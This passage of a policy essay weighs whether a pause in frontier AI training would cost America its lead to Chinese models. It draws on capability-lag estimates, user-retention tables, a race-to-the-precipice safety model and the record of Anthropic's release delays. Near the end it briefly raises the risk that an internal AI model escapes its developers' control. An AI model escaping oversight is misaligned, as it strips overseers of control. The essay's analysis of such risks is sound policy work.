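Caixin Global (2026) reported the Stanford figure. Both July estimates are for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). They differ because the Epoch index gives more credit for hard tests, while the Artificial Analysis index at the time gave more weight to short programming jobs and agent tasks. scaling01 preferred the Epoch index for that reason, but had to calculate Kimi K3's score on it from preliminary results.

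The December scores, reported by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng on the Chinese site ifeng, make the gap look much wider. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth. But Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old ones. Qi thinks that the new tests are fairer because they include real software engineering and scientific work, and that they may reveal a gap older tests missed.

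Comparisons of open-weight and closed models offer a rough check, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and they show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged by four months in general, but in October it put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.

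All the figures in months measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. To judge a training pause, we need to know how long Chinese developers would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped improving. This will be longer than the reported lag if they improve more slowly than the leader did. Suppose the leader has been gaining 18 points a year on some index, the follower gains 14, and the gap is eight points. The leader was at the follower's current level 5.3 months ago, but the follower would need 6.9 months to close the gap during a pause.

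scaling01 made a forecast of this kind for Mythos Preview, the powerful model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The general trend of Chinese models would match its estimated score in March 2027, 11 months later. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai, would get there in late December 2026, after just under nine months. In August, Rhodium Group also expected China to field a model of that level within months.

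On these estimates, America would probably still be ahead after a six-month training pause but not after a year-long one. America could do better than this because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy during a pause, or worse if American companies need months to restart.

A rival can also win users without catching up to the leader. Cheap Chinese models accounted for most of the growth on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026, when no pause was in force. A pause would add to the loss of users only if it made that shift faster or more permanent.

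### How much of a head start would last

Suppose a pause lets China win ten million users it would not otherwise have won. If 15 per cent of them leave each year, 44 per cent (0.85⁵), or 4.4 million, remain after five years. If half leave each year, 3 per cent (0.5⁵), or about 300,000, remain.

| Share of users leaving each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
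| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 11% | 89% | 70% | 56% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

The top row is close to what Britain's competition regulator found for cloud providers. The second row matches the share of companies that told Menlo Ventures in 2025 that they had changed model supplier in the past year. At that rate a head start would fade slowly. But the users who stay would matter less as the market grows. If the market reaches 400 million users after five years, the 4.4 million who remain in the 15 per cent case would be about 1 per cent of it.

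An average leaving rate can make a head start look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose half of the new users leave at 50 per cent a year and the other half at 5 per cent. The average rate in the first year is 27.5 per cent. If that rate stayed constant, 20 per cent of users would remain after five years. The actual share would be 40 per cent, because most of the first group leave early and most of the second group stay.

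Governments and hospitals are probably among the slowest to switch AI models, which matters for political power. A rival that kept only 3 per cent of its new users could still have some leverage if one of them was a country's tax office. But it would need to be able to withdraw the service, which it can't do if the tax office runs a downloaded model.

The calculation also leaves out network effects, in which existing users attract new ones. Where these effects are strong, a head start can grow after the pause ends. AI models have shown little sign of them so far, but if a pause lasted long enough for one company's agents to become the usual way firms deal with each other, it would be more dangerous than the table suggests.

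### How belief in lock-in makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

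A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Belief in lock-in raises *e*, because a rival's win looks worse to a team that expects never to recover from it.

Suppose there are *n* teams, all equally careful, and nobody knows how capable any of them is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. They end up at

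*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.83 and a 17 per cent chance of disaster. If both teams come to believe in lock-in and enmity rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster rises to 44 per cent. The teams behave the same way whether the belief is true or false.

If the belief is false, the teams have taken the extra risk for nothing, and each team's expected payoff, calculated at the true enmity of 0.6, falls from 0.58 to 0.39, a loss of one third. If the belief is true, racing gives each team only 0.31, while an agreement to be fully safe would give each 0.55. The agreement is worth about twice as much to them as at the lower enmity, but cheating is also more tempting, because the first small cut in safety brings four times the net gain.

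What the teams know about each other also changes the result:

| What teams know (two teams, *μ* = 1) | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.6 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 44% |
| Their own capability only | 58% | 65% |
| Everybody's capability | 48% | 63% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. Inspectors checking compliance with a pause agreement would reveal how capable each side was. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides might race more dangerously than if they had never shared that information.

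When all teams' capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 if *e* is 0.6 but only 0.5 if *e* is 0.9. This supports Amodei's view that a lead allows the front-runner to be careful. But fear of lock-in raises *e*, so a leader who fears it will choose a lower safety level with the same lead.

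Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, and their percentages are not forecasts. Companies that sell foundation models compete repeatedly, and one that loses customers this year can win them back next year. Evidence that users switch is therefore a reason to choose a lower *e*, though someone who fears Chinese weapons more than Chinese market share would still set it above zero.

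Competition can make ordinary products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build on the same AI model and lose money when it makes mistakes, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally led these companies to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profits, though the model's developer could still spend too little. The result covers minor errors, which hurt the company responsible. If a company caused a catastrophe that hurt everybody, it would bear only a small part of the damage.

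### The critics of racing, and the replies

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and careful debate about safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was sprinting towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and warned that Americans could start a race by acting as if it were.

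The Chinese experts quoted in Qi's article see both Amodei's proposed slowdown and the opposition to it as ways of holding China back. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that view, but the view is easy to believe when an American proposal openly aims to preserve an American lead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can point to some events since 2025. Rhodium Group reports that the founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu told employees in July 2026 that the company still sought artificial general intelligence, and that DeepSeek shares this goal. But these are companies' goals, and the government's best-known targets concern use. It wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium also sees China competing for foreign markets with cheap models that are good enough. Its account makes a Chinese rush to superintelligence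 look less likely, but gives people who worry about lock-in more reason to think that China is competing for users.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, as supporters of racing assume, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers, produce a system that nobody controls, or concentrate so much power that democracy fails at home. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks America must keep developing AI while China does, but also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

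Someone who opposes a pause because of lock-in can reply that they never assumed superintelligence, only that China would gain influence through its customers, as a successful exporter might. But that would be a much smaller loss than the dangers a pause is meant to reduce, so the fourth premise becomes hard to defend. To make the loss large enough, they have to assume very powerful AI, and then they face Katzke and Futerman's objection.

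Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together than race, but each would rather race than hold back alone. For example, one side's payoffs might be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds 67 per cent. If lock-in is weak, the side that held back alone can later recover some of its users, so its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore easier to justify for someone who doubts lock-in, but still not justified for someone who, like Amodei, thinks the chance of Chinese cooperation is very low.

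That chance can change. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the two leaders' autumn meeting that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. Rhodium Group thinks shared fear of AI cyberattacks is pushing both governments towards common limits on access to the strongest models. Companies could help by preparing a pause that starts only if others join. Under Anthropic's proposal, as summarised by Fudan University, leading laboratories would coordinate to slow or pause training so that work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) has time to catch up.

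### What delays have cost so far

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

The delay of about a year may have kept Anthropic from winning the consumer market, where ChatGPT has had the largest audience ever since. Among businesses, OpenAI's early lead did not last, and Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic had overtaken it by 2025 despite the delay. This is the closest thing to a test of a release pause by one company, though nobody can say how an earlier Claude would have done, since much of ChatGPT's success came from a simple product that attracted enormous attention.

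Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. It limited access because of the model's hacking ability. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had had access since 24 February, though perhaps to an earlier version. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after employees reportedly first had access. Those 105 days are about half of the seven months by which Chinese models had trailed on average.

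A delay like this makes rivals look closer than they are. Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5, but nearly five months after Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview. scaling01 suspects that much of China's apparent catch-up in July was due to American companies holding back their best models.

Anthropic has not published what the restriction cost in sales. If a general release would have raised its revenue by 20 per cent during those 63 days, it lost about 3.5 per cent of a year's revenue. The loss would last only if customers signed with a rival in those weeks and then stayed. In September, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the commercial race after two profitable quarters in a row, but it might have done better still without the delay. Anthropic also kept selling other strong models, so its experience is weak evidence about a company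 with nothing else to sell.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Some people in and around the companies want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. One proposal is for the companies to keep the models in-house and give outsiders limited access by selling products for business, science and mathematics.

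OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company gave a figure for any lost business, and it is too early to see a loss in their market shares.

Keeping models internal would pause releases but not training. The companies could keep using their best models for AI research, so the policy would do little harm to America's position if self-improving AI decides the race. But they would lose customers, which is the loss that matters if lock-in decides it. Anthropic also pointed out that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model could still escape its developers' control, so a release pause may lose market share without removing the danger that worries employees most. A training pause would do more to reduce that danger and might lose the companies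 fewer customers, at least for the first few months.

Companies and governments also count the losses differently. If Anthropic held back a model and its customers moved to Google, Anthropic would lose as much as if they had moved to Moonshot, a Chinese company, but the United States would lose very little. Executives may therefore have a strong commercial reason to fear a pause even when the argument about national competition with China is weak.

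A rule that applied to all companies would protect a cautious one from its American rivals, which helps to explain why more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics accused them of being naive about China and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. But the industry could stop only if its main companies acted together, because a company that stopped alone would lose its customers to the others.
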